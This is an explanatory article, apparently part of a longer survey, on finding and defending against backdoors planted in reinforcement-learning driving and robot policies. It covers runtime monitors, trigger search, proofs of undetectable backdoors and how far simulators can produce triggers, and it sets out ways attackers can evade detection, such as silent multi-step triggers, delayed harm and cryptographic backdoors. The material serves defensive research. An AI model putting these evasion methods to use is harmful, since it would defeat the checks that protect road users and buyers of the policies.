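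An autoencoder did much better, recovering 94% to 100% of the lost return in all four cases. It is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild clean observations, and it can capture curved patterns that a linear projection can't. The failure in the table is therefore a weakness of linear projection, and a better filter may catch some triggers that resemble normal data.

But the good action in the network task is always the same, so a filter could destroy most of the information in an observation and still get a perfect score. This may be why eight clean observations worked as well as 2,048. A filter for a driving policy would have to preserve enough information to tell a clear road from a blocked one. The experiments used recorded network data, not robots or vehicles.

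### Looking inside the network

A trigger that looks ordinary on the screen still has to change what the policy does, so Vyas and colleagues looked for it in the network's neuron activations. They tested this in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent must get past a river of lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, and when it appeared, the backdoored agent walked into the lava.

The detector learns the normal activation range of 64 neurons from 10,000 clean episodes. It treats the lowest and highest 2% of activations as unusual and flags an episode that contains too many of them. It caught 92% of the triggered episodes and falsely flagged 3% of the clean ones.

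These figures are for the best of nine detectors, each tried at 80 alarm levels. Picking the best requires triggered episodes, which a real defender doesn't have, so performance in practice would probably be somewhat worse. The detector also needs access to the network itself, so a buyer with only black-box access can't use it.

### Watching the policy's choices

BehaviorGuard, a method from 2026, looks at the probabilities the policy assigns to its possible actions. This requires less access than reading neurons but more than seeing only the chosen action. For each step, the program computes

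drift = ½ × the sum over all actions of ((p − μ)/σ)²

where p is the probability of an action now, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs.

Suppose the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate:

| Action | Mean in clean runs | Standard deviation | Probability now | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Hold speed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
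| Accelerate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 16 |

The drift is ½ × 18 = 9, compared with an average of 1.5 for clean steps. The program intervenes when the drift exceeds the 95th percentile of clean steps five times in a row. It then replaces the policy's action half the time with the most common action at the same point in clean runs, until the drift falls back below that level.

This worked well in Atari games with 1,000 clean episodes for calibration. On Breakout, the trigger reduced the average score from 445 to 33, and the correction raised it to 518. In three contests between simulated MuJoCo robots, a version adapted to several agents detected 88% to 92% of triggered runs at a false alarm rate of 1%.

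The replacement action depends only on how much time has passed, not on what is happening. This may be tolerable in a game that starts the same way each time. A car 3.2 seconds into a crossing can't safely do whatever was most common at 3.2 seconds in earlier crossings, because this time there may be a cyclist in front of it. The drift score has a similar problem, since it compares an emergency stop with average driving.

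*BehaviorGuard* describes drift as a general sign of backdoors, but the drift scores of backdoored policies were more scattered than those of clean policies in Breakout and more concentrated in a robot contest. The paper leaves to future work recalibrating the method when conditions change and testing it against an attacker who trains the policy to keep its drift low. The experiments included no physical robots or driving.

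### Scoring unfamiliar steps

PolicyGuard, also from 2026, needs only the observations and the chosen actions. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an uncertainty, which is low near the model's training data and rises further away. An observation and an action can each be common while the combination is rare, such as a clear view of a stopped van followed by acceleration. So the method can, in principle, flag the policy's response even when the trigger looks ordinary.

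The model takes complete runs as input, but the defender needs a warning during the run. The program therefore joins the run so far to the endings of recorded clean runs. It calculates the uncertainty of the current step in each combination and averages the middle half of the results.

Learning normal behaviour takes 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps each, far more clean data than the other methods need. The method scored a triggered step as more abnormal than a clean one about 86% of the time, both across three Atari games and across four MuJoCo contests. In one test, it caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of clean steps.

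It also worked when the attacker had added a separate program that takes over when the trigger appears, instead of training the backdoor into the network. In this case, a triggered step scored higher than a clean one about 87% of the time, while the search with a learned opponent did no better than chance.

*PolicyGuard* proves that triggered steps receive higher scores on average, assuming that the model places them further from its clean reference points than normal steps. Whether that assumption holds is most of what a defender would want to know. None of the experiments used a trigger like the missing tile. The method gives a warning but does not choose a safer action, and according to the paper, nobody has validated it outside simulation.

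### False alarms at ten decisions a second

At a false alarm rate of 10% per step, the intersection car would have a false alarm about once a second. Even at 1%, it would have one every ten seconds.

To prevent this, BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five unusual steps in a row. If clean steps were independent and each had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, five in a row would start about once in 3.2 million steps (1/0.05⁵), or once every 3.7 days of continuous driving. But successive steps are closely related. A car that brakes for a pedestrian may behave unusually for two seconds, or twenty steps, so the program could intervene while the policy is doing the right thing.

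The false alarm rate per episode is also a problem. If a trigger appears in one crossing out of a million and the detector wrongly flags 3% of crossings, it raises about 30,000 false alarms for every attack. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human operator after an alarm. An operator who gets that many false alarms would probably stop taking alarms seriously, and may not have time to react to a real one.

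A rate of unnecessary corrections that is acceptable in Atari may be far too high for a car. An unnecessary correction in the game loses a few points, while unnecessary hard braking on a road can cause a crash.

### Replanning when a known trigger appears

Plan2Cleanse avoids most of these interruptions by intervening only near triggers that its earlier search found. During operation, it checks whether the opponent's latest action falls in a region around one of those triggers. If so, it copies the current situation into a simulator and tries alternatives to the policy's next action.

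The program generates simulated attempts by adding random noise to the suspect policy's own actions for the first few steps, then letting the policy continue unaltered. The policy's original action remains one of the candidates. The program carries out the first action of the attempt with the highest return, and gives control back to the policy when the opponent's actions no longer match a known trigger.

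In Run to Goal, Chen and colleagues measured how often the backdoored Humanoid won when its opponent used the trigger. It won 34.7% of games without correction, 39.7% after retraining with PolicyCleanse and 53.3% with replanning. A clean policy won 47.0%. Replanning probably does more than cancel the trigger here, because it lets the robot look ahead, which the clean policy can't do. Ant won fewer games with replanning (31.3%) than with retraining (40.3%).

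They also compared the method with Bharti's filter on two Atari games, using small visible patches as triggers:

| Defence | Pong, trigger | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Bharti's filter | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.5 | 22.9 |

The filter did slightly better than replanning when the trigger was present and slightly worse when it was absent, because replanning left the policy unchanged. Replanning also needed no clean data. The trigger was a patch in an otherwise unchanging part of the screen, which is the kind that suits the filter best.

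The filter's effect on clean performance is less certain than the table suggests. It lowered the clean Breakout score by about 6% here, but by 52% in the *BehaviorGuard* experiments, from 445 to 212. The amount of clean data probably doesn't explain the difference, since the first case used 12,000 steps and the second used ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each. The number of directions kept might explain it, but this hasn't been established.

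### Milliseconds to act

Correcting one action in the MuJoCo games takes about 2,000 simulated steps (500 attempts of four steps each). Chen and colleagues report the delay only for their radio network, where 50 simulated steps took 26.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer. At the same speed, 2,000 steps would take about one second. The intersection car makes a decision every 100 milliseconds. At 14 metres per second, it would travel about 15 metres while waiting for the first correction.

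Running all 500 attempts in parallel would cut the wait to the time taken by four successive steps. A fast physics engine might finish those in 100 milliseconds, but a simulator that also renders camera images might take longer. In the DriveSim trial of adaptive stress testing, a step took nearly nine seconds on average.

Four steps may also be too few for driving. They cover 0.4 seconds, while a car that brakes from 14 metres per second at 7 metres per second squared takes two seconds to stop. The program would have to simulate 20 steps to check whether braking avoids the crash, which raises the total to 10,000 steps per correction. Chen and colleagues argue that short simulations can tolerate moderate inaccuracies, but a longer one gives errors about the other drivers more time to grow.

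A vehicle could instead use a fallback, such as braking gently whenever an opponent's action matches a known trigger. This takes almost no computation, but stopping in an intersection is not always safe.

Neither replanning nor a fallback tied to known triggers can respond to a trigger the search missed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't cover every sequence and recommend repeating it with different random seeds. If every attempt misses the planted braking pattern, the oncoming car's movements match no known trigger, and the program lets the policy drive into the cross traffic.

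## Does a trigger leave a signal that a search can follow?

A combination lock with six steps and ten choices at each step has 1,000,000 possible combinations. If the lock clicks after every correct choice, a thief needs at most ten trials per step, or 60 in all. If it gives no sign until all six choices are right, the thief may have to try every combination.

Even occasional clicks shorten the search considerably. A lock that clicks after the third and sixth choices takes at most 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 trials. The difficulty of a search therefore depends less on the number of possible sequences than on whether the policy reacts to an unfinished trigger. Sceptics expect a capable attacker to build a trigger that causes no reaction until it is complete. Those who favour searching reply that the policy does tend to react to parts of the triggers attackers actually plant.

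### Triggers that stay silent until complete

Suppose the trigger at the intersection is a sequence of six moves by an oncoming car, each chosen from ten options, and the suspect policy drives normally through the first five. A tree search that scores each branch by how much return the policy loses will score a sequence with five correct moves no better than one with none, so the score won't guide the search back to that branch to try the sixth move.

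Under the two-part definition of a backdoored policy, the state stays normal until the last move. If real policies matched this definition perfectly, a guided search would have no signal to follow.

The search program could even do worse than random search. Hard braking by the oncoming car makes the tested car slow down and lose a little reward, so the program tries more sequences that begin with hard braking. If the trigger begins with gentle acceleration, and the program draws only a fifth of its first moves from the whole range, it will take about five times as long as random search to try that opening as often.

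### Harm that comes late or costs little

A policy can also react to its trigger in a way that the score doesn't register. Suppose the car drives normally for a minute after the trigger and then runs a red light into another car. At ten steps a second, the crash comes 600 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 shrinks to

100 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24

which is less than the reward of 1 for a single successful crossing. A search that ends each run after 60 steps would not see the crash at all.

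The defender can stop discounting later rewards and run each attempt for longer. But runs of 600 steps take ten times as much computation as runs of 60, and the extra traffic adds random variation to the return. The harm may also depend on something else, such as a pedestrian being at the next crossing.

The published detection rates are weak evidence about delayed harm. In *BACKDOORL*, the attack used in most of these tests, the planted behaviour fails in as few steps as possible because an agent's memory doesn't last long, and a policy that waits has to remember that it has seen the trigger. Chen and colleagues found that the length of the sequences they searched made little difference over a broad range, as expected when the policy starts to fail at once. A policy with a longer memory could behave differently.

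Other harms don't lower the reward, however long the run lasts. If the reward covers only collisions and reaching the far side, a triggered policy can pass cyclists with 20 centimetres to spare and keep its full return. Chen and colleagues point out that the defender can replace the return with a rule that detects a specific event, such as a fall for the Humanoid robot. For the car, the rule might be a minimum distance from cyclists. Such rules detect only harms the defender thought of in advance, so an attacker can escape detection by choosing a harm they don't cover.

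When the harm consists of lost reward, hiding it usually weakens the attack. Attempts to evade PolicyCleanse by making the agent fail slowly mostly produced triggers that barely worked. A crash at the intersection is similarly hard to hide from a score that includes crashes, although an attacker can still hide the sequence of events that leads to it.

### A backdoor that no efficient tester can find

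The sceptics also have a proof, from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to keep a secret way of getting any application approved, for example by changing the last few digits of the amount requested.

They compare two training procedures. Train is the honest one. Backdoor returns a classifier and a secret key, and anyone with the key can alter an input slightly so that the classifier changes its answer. Now let A be any testing program that can send inputs to a classifier and read the answers, and that ends by printing 1 or 0. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient A,

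|P(A prints 1 after testing an honest classifier) − P(A prints 1 after testing a backdoored one)| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, and it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ when n is 128.

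They prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a matching backdoor that is black-box undetectable. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

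No efficient program without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This limit applies to tree search and any other efficient search, as well as to random trials. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that examples of triggered inputs don't help anyone produce new ones. A defender who recorded one attack could block that exact input, but the recording wouldn't help them find others.

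The theorem compares the backdoored classifier with an honestly trained one, so a tester may still find natural failures that both share. The theorem also requires inputs long enough to hold a secret. If an oncoming car has five possible moves at each step, a fast simulator could try all 9.8 million ten-step sequences. A trigger as hard to guess as a 128-bit key would take at least 56 such moves, or 5.6 seconds at ten steps a second, and the policy would have to read them correctly through noisy sensors. A camera image can hold a much longer secret, although noise is a problem there too.

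Inspecting a model's weights doesn't always reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that two simple kinds of network can contain a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect, even with a complete description of the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turned one of these cases into working code, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to networks with deliberately scrambled inner workings.

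### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

If a defender can't find the trigger in advance, it may still be possible to recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that answers yes or no.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
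3. The attacker chooses a second function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw random inputs with its answers. With unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

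1 − (a constant) × d × ε

or one half, if that is higher. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The defender uses m − 1 random examples to predict the correct answer to the suspicious input, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. The prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, which is 1% when d = 1,000 and m = 100,000. If f and f* disagree on one input in 100 million, there is about a 0.1% chance that the examples include such an input. If they disagree on one in 10,000, the examples will include about ten, and the prediction is no longer reliable. The defender repeats the procedure with new examples and takes a majority vote.

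A rarer trigger is therefore harder to search for but easier to recognise, if the defender has enough examples. For a large neural network, d can be in the millions, so the defender may need an impractical number of examples.

Computing time is another obstacle. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that a program can learn efficiently, and for some classes that no program can learn efficiently. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, and therefore none can cover every neural network, because large networks can implement such circuits.

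The attacker in the game also cannot choose the trigger, a condition Christiano and colleagues impose because planting an undetectable backdoor would otherwise be too easy. In the intersection case, the attacker can choose the trigger and may pick a scene unlike any in the defender's examples. The positive results therefore do not guarantee that a monitor in the car would detect the planted braking pattern.

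### Do the proofs apply to policies that act over time?

Both papers study functions that map one input to one output, whereas a policy makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what it observes next.

The black-box theorem still seems to apply in a simple case. Suppose a policy has no memory, chooses between braking and accelerating, and has a trigger that fits in one camera image. A tester who runs it in a simulator only sends it images one at a time and reads its choices. If the simulator runs efficiently, the whole test is one efficient program, and the theorem rules out such a program finding the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues do not draw this inference.

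For a trigger spread over many steps, one could treat the whole history as a single long input, but no published proof appears to cover such policies in general. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), which uses secret keys to watermark AI agents, says that constructions for classifiers cannot be directly reused when an agent reasons and acts in several steps. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) proves cryptographic hardness in reinforcement learning, but for learning a policy. It stresses that the learner's own actions help determine the data, which makes such proofs different from those for classifiers.

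*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) bounds how far a backdoored policy's return on clean inputs can differ from a clean policy's. This bound helps explain why backdoored policies look normal in ordinary tests, but it doesn't limit a search for triggers.

The results of Christiano and colleagues are harder to apply to driving. Their defender learns from independent random examples, while successive observations in a drive depend on each other and on the policy's earlier actions. A defender would at least need examples from many separate drives.

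### What ordinary training can plant

A proof that some backdoors are impossible to find doesn't show that most are. Similarly, the product of two large primes may be infeasible to factor with any known method, but finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial because half of all whole numbers are even. However, an attacker can deliberately choose a backdoor that is hard to find if the available means of attack allow it.

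*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from labelled examples. In a poisoning attack, which is a common way to plant a backdoor, the attacker adds training examples with chosen answers, and the model learns from them when to misbehave. If this works, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

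Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

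With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models were 86% to 94% accurate when applying the easy rule to new lists, and the defender's models were 85% to 93% accurate. Under the hard rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The backdoored models had memorised most of the training lists without learning the hard rule.

This helps against an attacker who can only tamper with training data, but less against a dishonest vendor, who can write a secret directly into the weights. Vendors are the main worry for a buyer of pretrained policies. Kaneko also assumes that the defender has access to the weights.

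A rule can also be easy to learn from examples but hard to find by search, because the search has to find the first example. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make examples of the trigger hard to obtain, and measures how hard for triggers made of several text strings that must all appear. The attacker deliberately taught the model to ignore incomplete triggers by including training examples with only some of the strings.

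The defender searched for examples using Piccolo, an existing method that relies on the model's weights. For triggers of one or two strings, the resulting examples were as good as ones labelled with the true rule. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine strings, some of the five runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

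The search could follow a signal because it scored the probability the model assigned to the harmful answer, which can rise before the answer itself changes. A defender who sees a policy's action probabilities might be able to follow a similar signal. At the intersection, half the trigger might raise the probability of accelerating from 1% to 4% while the car continues to brake, so a defender who sees only the chosen action would miss the change.

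### The evidence from a simulated radio network

Chen and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether triggers planted in control policies leave a signal, using a simulated mobile phone network. The policy assigns phones to base stations and sets how much power each gets. The adversary controls one phone and sends a sequence of false signal measurements. A sequence counts as a trigger if it disrupts another phone's previously stable connection.

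The researchers divided the backdoored policies into three groups by how readily they responded to their triggers. The table shows the share of searches that found a trigger within 1,000 episodes:

| Search method | Responds almost every time | Responds moderately often | Responds rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (Plan2Cleanse) | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.735 |
| Learned opponent (PolicyCleanse) | 0.949 | 0.484 | 0.121 |
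| Random moves | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

The learned opponent did slightly better than tree search on the most responsive policies. On the least responsive policies, it missed the trigger in nearly nine out of ten searches, while tree search missed it in about one out of four.

The comparison with random moves matters more for the sceptics' argument. If every episode has the same chance of success, random search on the least responsive policies finds a trigger about once in 66,000 episodes, while tree search finds one about once in 750. The difference would not be this large if a trigger gave no signal until it was complete and exact. Incomplete or inexact triggers probably disturb the connection enough for the search to improve on them.

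The Humanoid tests also support this, since tree search succeeded even when the only reward was a win or a loss. Perhaps a partly triggered robot loses more often, which would be enough to guide the search.

Detection also depended on how far the phones were from the base station. Far from the station, where the maximum normal data rate was below 0.5 gigabytes per second, tree search found triggers in 72% of attempts and the learned opponent in 40%. Close to the station, where the rate could exceed 5 gigabytes per second, detection was harder and the two methods performed about equally. Chen and colleagues explain that a strong normal signal masks the trigger's effect.

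A tester could use this by starting the search where the policy has little room for error. A slight delay in braking that changes nothing on a dry, empty road might cause a collision on a wet road with a van approaching, and so reveal an incomplete trigger. Natural failures would also be more common there, so the tester would need to run a clean policy through the same situations for comparison.

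These experiments don't settle what a determined attacker could do. "Responds rarely" describes how often the trigger works, not whether an incomplete trigger has any effect. A trigger that seldom works is of limited use to an attacker, but one that has no effect until it is complete can work every time. The policies all learned their triggers by imitating examples, the method most likely to leave partial responses. An attacker could also screen policies with tree search before release, since Chen and colleagues have published their code.

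### What a failed search means

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that low-probability triggers may remain undiscovered, which they consider a limit of most search methods. They recommend repeating the search, which helps when it failed by bad luck. If each attempt has a 73.5% chance of success, five independent attempts all fail only about once in 770 cases. Repetition helps much less against a silent lock. Chen and colleagues' 500 seeds allowed up to 500,000 trials. That many random trials would open a six-step silent lock only about 39% of the time, and a ten-step one about 0.005% of the time.

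The rule of three does not apply to a guided search, because it assumes independent runs drawn from a fixed distribution, and in a guided search each run depends on the results of earlier ones. A million guided attempts without a failure therefore do not show that the failure rate is below three in a million, on the road or in the simulator.

What the defender can do is update an earlier estimate. Let a be the probability, before the search, that the policy has a trigger, and let s be the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing,

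P(trigger) = a(1 − s) / (a(1 − s) + 1 − a)

Suppose the defender starts with a = 10%. A search with s = 0.735 reduces a to 2.9%, while one with s = 0.121 reduces it only to 8.9%. If the trigger is a long silent lock, s is close to zero and a hardly changes.

The defender rarely knows which kind of trigger to expect. Suppose the 10% is split evenly between triggers like those in the radio network and silent locks. Five failed searches nearly rule out the first kind, and the estimate falls to about 5.3%. Another thousand failed searches would leave it at 5.3%, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from triggers that the search can't find.

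A defender can estimate s by planting triggers in other policies trained for the same task and checking how many the search finds. The planted set should include triggers that cause delayed harm and triggers trained with near misses, since using only easy triggers would make the estimate too high. Even then, the estimate covers only the attacks the defender knows how to build.

Where the policy came from can therefore matter more than further searching. If the developer trained it in-house and the main risk is poisoned data, Kaneko's result makes a cryptographic trigger unlikely, but not a long silent combination. If an untrusted vendor supplied the trained network, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the buyer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. They suggest making the vendor prove that it ran the agreed training procedure, including the random numbers it started from. For classifiers,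 they also propose averaging the outputs over slightly altered copies of each input, which can cancel a trigger that depends on small changes. But the buyer has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who learns how much the copies are altered can plant a trigger large enough to survive the averaging.

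## Can the simulator produce the trigger at all?

The searches that found planted triggers all ran in simulators that could produce those triggers. A buyer who tests a driving policy can't be sure that their simulator can do the same. If the trigger depends on something that never happens in the simulator, the search will fail no matter how long it runs.

### Three gaps

Sometimes the simulator can't represent the trigger. Suppose the intersection policy misbehaves when a lorry's LED lights flicker in the camera image. Many of these lights switch on and off too fast for people to notice, but a camera can catch some of the dark moments. A simulator that draws every lamp as constantly lit can't reproduce the flicker. For a robot arm, the trigger might be a faint vibration of the table, picked up by the force sensor in the arm's wrist. A simulator that models the table as rigid and fixed to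 the floor can't produce that vibration.

In other cases the simulator could show the trigger, but the test program has no setting for it. The simulator may be able to draw an oncoming car with its hazard lights on, but if the test program varies only positions and speeds, the lights stay off in every run. Similarly, a physics engine can turn a bottle to any angle, but if the test program always places it with the label facing the camera, the back of the bottle never appears in the robot arm's camera images.

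Even when the simulator has the right setting, its range or timing can also exclude the trigger. Suppose the trigger is the oncoming car braking for half a second, releasing the brake and braking again. If the test program picks a new acceleration for that car only once a second, no simulated car brakes for just half a second. With the robot arm, the program might shift the bottle by up to five centimetres before the arm starts to move, while the trigger is a two-centimetre nudge as the fingers close.

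Some of these gaps are much easier to close than others. A tester can find a narrow range by reading the settings and widen it in a minute. A programmer might add a control for hazard lights in an afternoon. To simulate flicker, the developer needs a model of the camera's exposure and measurements to check it against. Someone also has to think of flicker, since nobody can list everything a simulator leaves out.

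Measures that save computing time can leave a simulator unable to produce some triggers. One of the low-compute simulators that Koren and colleagues used for adaptive stress testing advanced in half-second steps, which are too coarse to represent a 0.2-second tap on the brakes.

The defender can rule out some gaps by looking at the policy's inputs. A policy that receives only the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles can't detect a flickering lamp directly, although the flicker could affect it by making the perception software misjudge a vehicle's position. A policy that receives raw camera images could react to almost anything the camera records.

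### Triggers made of traffic

Some researchers have built triggers from the movements of other vehicles. Even a simple traffic simulator represents positions and speeds, so these triggers mostly avoid the first gap. Whether a test can produce them depends on how the tester allows the other cars to move.

The earliest of these studies, by Wang and colleagues (2020), used particular combinations of nearby vehicles' speeds and positions at a single moment as its trigger. *Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022) explains that the triggered policy then slowed down in a way that could cause a crash or a traffic jam. Yu and Liu instead used a short sequence of driving by one nearby car, which an adversary could perform without touching or connecting to the victim's car.

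The tested policies control lane changes and speed, choosing at each step to turn left, turn right, cruise, speed up or slow down. They have memory, so they can respond to how the traffic has been moving as well as where it is. Across three driving scenarios, planting the trigger changed the policies' ordinary performance by at most 3.1%, and the attack succeeded more than 98.5% of the time.

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from Plan2Cleanse, used the coordinated movement of two cars as a trigger. In one trigger, both cars pass the tested car at the same time. In another, one car brakes suddenly while the other overtakes. The policies had learned from a fixed set of recorded drives and were tested in MetaDrive, a research simulator, on maps of three levels of difficulty. The table shows results for one learning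 method, averaged over 100 runs per case. The ranges cover three triggers.

| Map | Reward, clean policy | Reward, backdoored policy without trigger | Failed trips, clean policy | Failed trips, backdoored policy without trigger | Failed trips with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 388 | 360–385 | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
| Medium | 319 | 300–310 | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 267 | 246–268 | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

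Without the trigger, the backdoored policies' average reward was never more than 8% below the clean policy's. They failed somewhat more often on the hard maps, where the largest difference was 33 failures in 100 against the clean policy's 18. That difference is about 2.5 times what chance alone would typically produce, but it is weaker evidence than it would be on its own because it is the largest of several comparisons. On the medium maps, two of the three backdoored policies did slightly better than the clean one.

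Backdoored policies trained with other methods looked less normal. A policy that imitated the recorded drives earned 211 on the easy maps when clean and 95 when backdoored. A third type lost about 9% of its reward on the hard maps when backdoored, while its failures rose from none to 37 in 100 trips. The absence of failures in the clean policy looks odd, because the same method failed when clean on 22% of the medium maps, which should be easier. If the comparison is right, counting failures can reveal a problem that barely shows in the average reward. But a buyer usually has no clean version of the policy for comparison, and a policy that fails on a third of hard trips may just look badly trained.

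Chen, Feng and colleagues also exposed backdoored policies to traffic that resembled the trigger without matching it. The policies failed in at most 13% of those runs. A tester who simulated two cars passing with slightly different timing from the trigger would probably notice nothing wrong.

### Would simulated cars move that way?

Replayed traffic contains a motion trigger only if real drivers performed it during the recording, at the right distance from the tested car. Since the replayed cars do not react to the tested car, even a small difference in its speed could spoil the timing.

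The Intelligent Driver Model can exclude a trigger completely. It sets a vehicle's acceleration to

a × (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²)

where a is the strongest acceleration the driver uses, v is the current speed and v₀ the desired speed. The gap to the vehicle in front is s, and s* is the gap the driver would like at that moment. On an empty road s is very large, so the last term disappears. An oncoming car that travels at 10 metres per second, wants to reach 14 and has a = 1.5 will accelerate at

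1.5 × (1 − (10/14)⁴) ≈ 1.1 metres per second squared

On a clear road, the acceleration shrinks to zero as the car approaches 14 metres per second and never becomes negative, so an oncoming car will not brake. It might brake twice if it is following another car that does, but the formula would alter the pattern. The formula also covers only speed, so a simulator needs a separate rule for overtaking.

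Traffic models that learn from recordings are more varied, but they learn to behave as people usually do. A manoeuvre that people almost never perform will be at least as rare in a good imitation.

Some motion triggers would turn up by accident. Suppose that on a busy motorway a car passes the tested car on the left once a minute on average, and another passes on the right once every two minutes, independently. The average time between cases where two passes begin within half a second of each other is

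60 × 120 / (2 × 0.5) = 7,200 seconds

or two hours. A trigger this loose would soon cause unexplained crashes in simulation or on the road. If the two cars also had to be at particular speeds and distances, the same coincidence might take thousands of hours.

A tester who controls the other cars doesn't have to wait for the trigger to appear. In the MetaDrive experiments, rule-based driver models with added rules for overtaking and braking moved the adversary's cars. A tester could have produced the same movements in the simulator, but only by giving the search control of two cars and allowing them to overtake.

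That second car makes the search much larger. With five possible moves at each of ten steps, one car has about 9.8 million sequences, while two cars together have 5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion. Searching over whole manoeuvres instead of single moves reduces the number. If each car performs one of six manoeuvres in each of three time slots, there are (6³)² = 46,656 combinations, and at one second per run a single computer can try them all in 13 hours. But if every available manoeuvre lasts three seconds, the search will never include braking for half a second.

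### Asking a generated world for the right scene

A generated world such as the Waymo World Model can produce a much wider range of scenes, because engineers can request an unusual object without building it first. But they still have to request it, and a written request for "an oncoming car that brakes twice" doesn't specify how hard the car brakes, how long it waits or how far away it is. Engineers can control other road users more precisely, but then they have to choose values and ranges, as with any other simulator. A program could generate thousands of requests, but they would cover only what its vocabulary and settings allow.

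A model trained on recorded video may also fail to render some triggers. It learns what usually happens next in a scene, so if a tester asks for two short taps on the brakes, the generated car might slow down smoothly, as most drivers would. The tester can check this by measuring the car's speed in the generated scene. Lamp flicker is harder to check. The training videos may contain it by accident, or video compression may have removed it, so the tester would need footage from the real camera to know whether the generated lamps behave correctly.

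A run in a generated world therefore tests a trigger only if the trigger appeared in the policy's inputs. The request that produced the scene doesn't prove that the trigger appeared.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo recalled its driverless taxis several times in 2026 after they mishandled situations that are easy to describe. The recalls are only a parallel here, since none involved a planted trigger, but they show how a natural failure can depend on a particular version of a familiar scene. The filings and news reports don't show what Waymo had simulated beforehand. Waymo may never have tested these situations, may have tested milder versions, or may have used simulations in which the cars performed better than they did on the road.

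On 20 April, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. In May it recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on higher-speed roads, they might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

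Waymo's February description of its World Model included a flooded cul-de-sac as an example, so the company could generate floods, at least in some form, before this incident. But a flooded cul-de-sac is a different test from a flooded 40-mile-an-hour road. The measure of success also matters, because this drive would have passed a test that measured only whether the car detected the water.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the filing, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If the second explanation is right,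 a car could pass one test with a construction zone and another with a freeway hazard, but fail when it met both together.

Waymo had updated the software on all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The last three came after Waymo had tightened its restrictions on 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. The company already knew by then that closed lanes were a problem, but knowing the type of scene was evidently not enough to cover all its variations.

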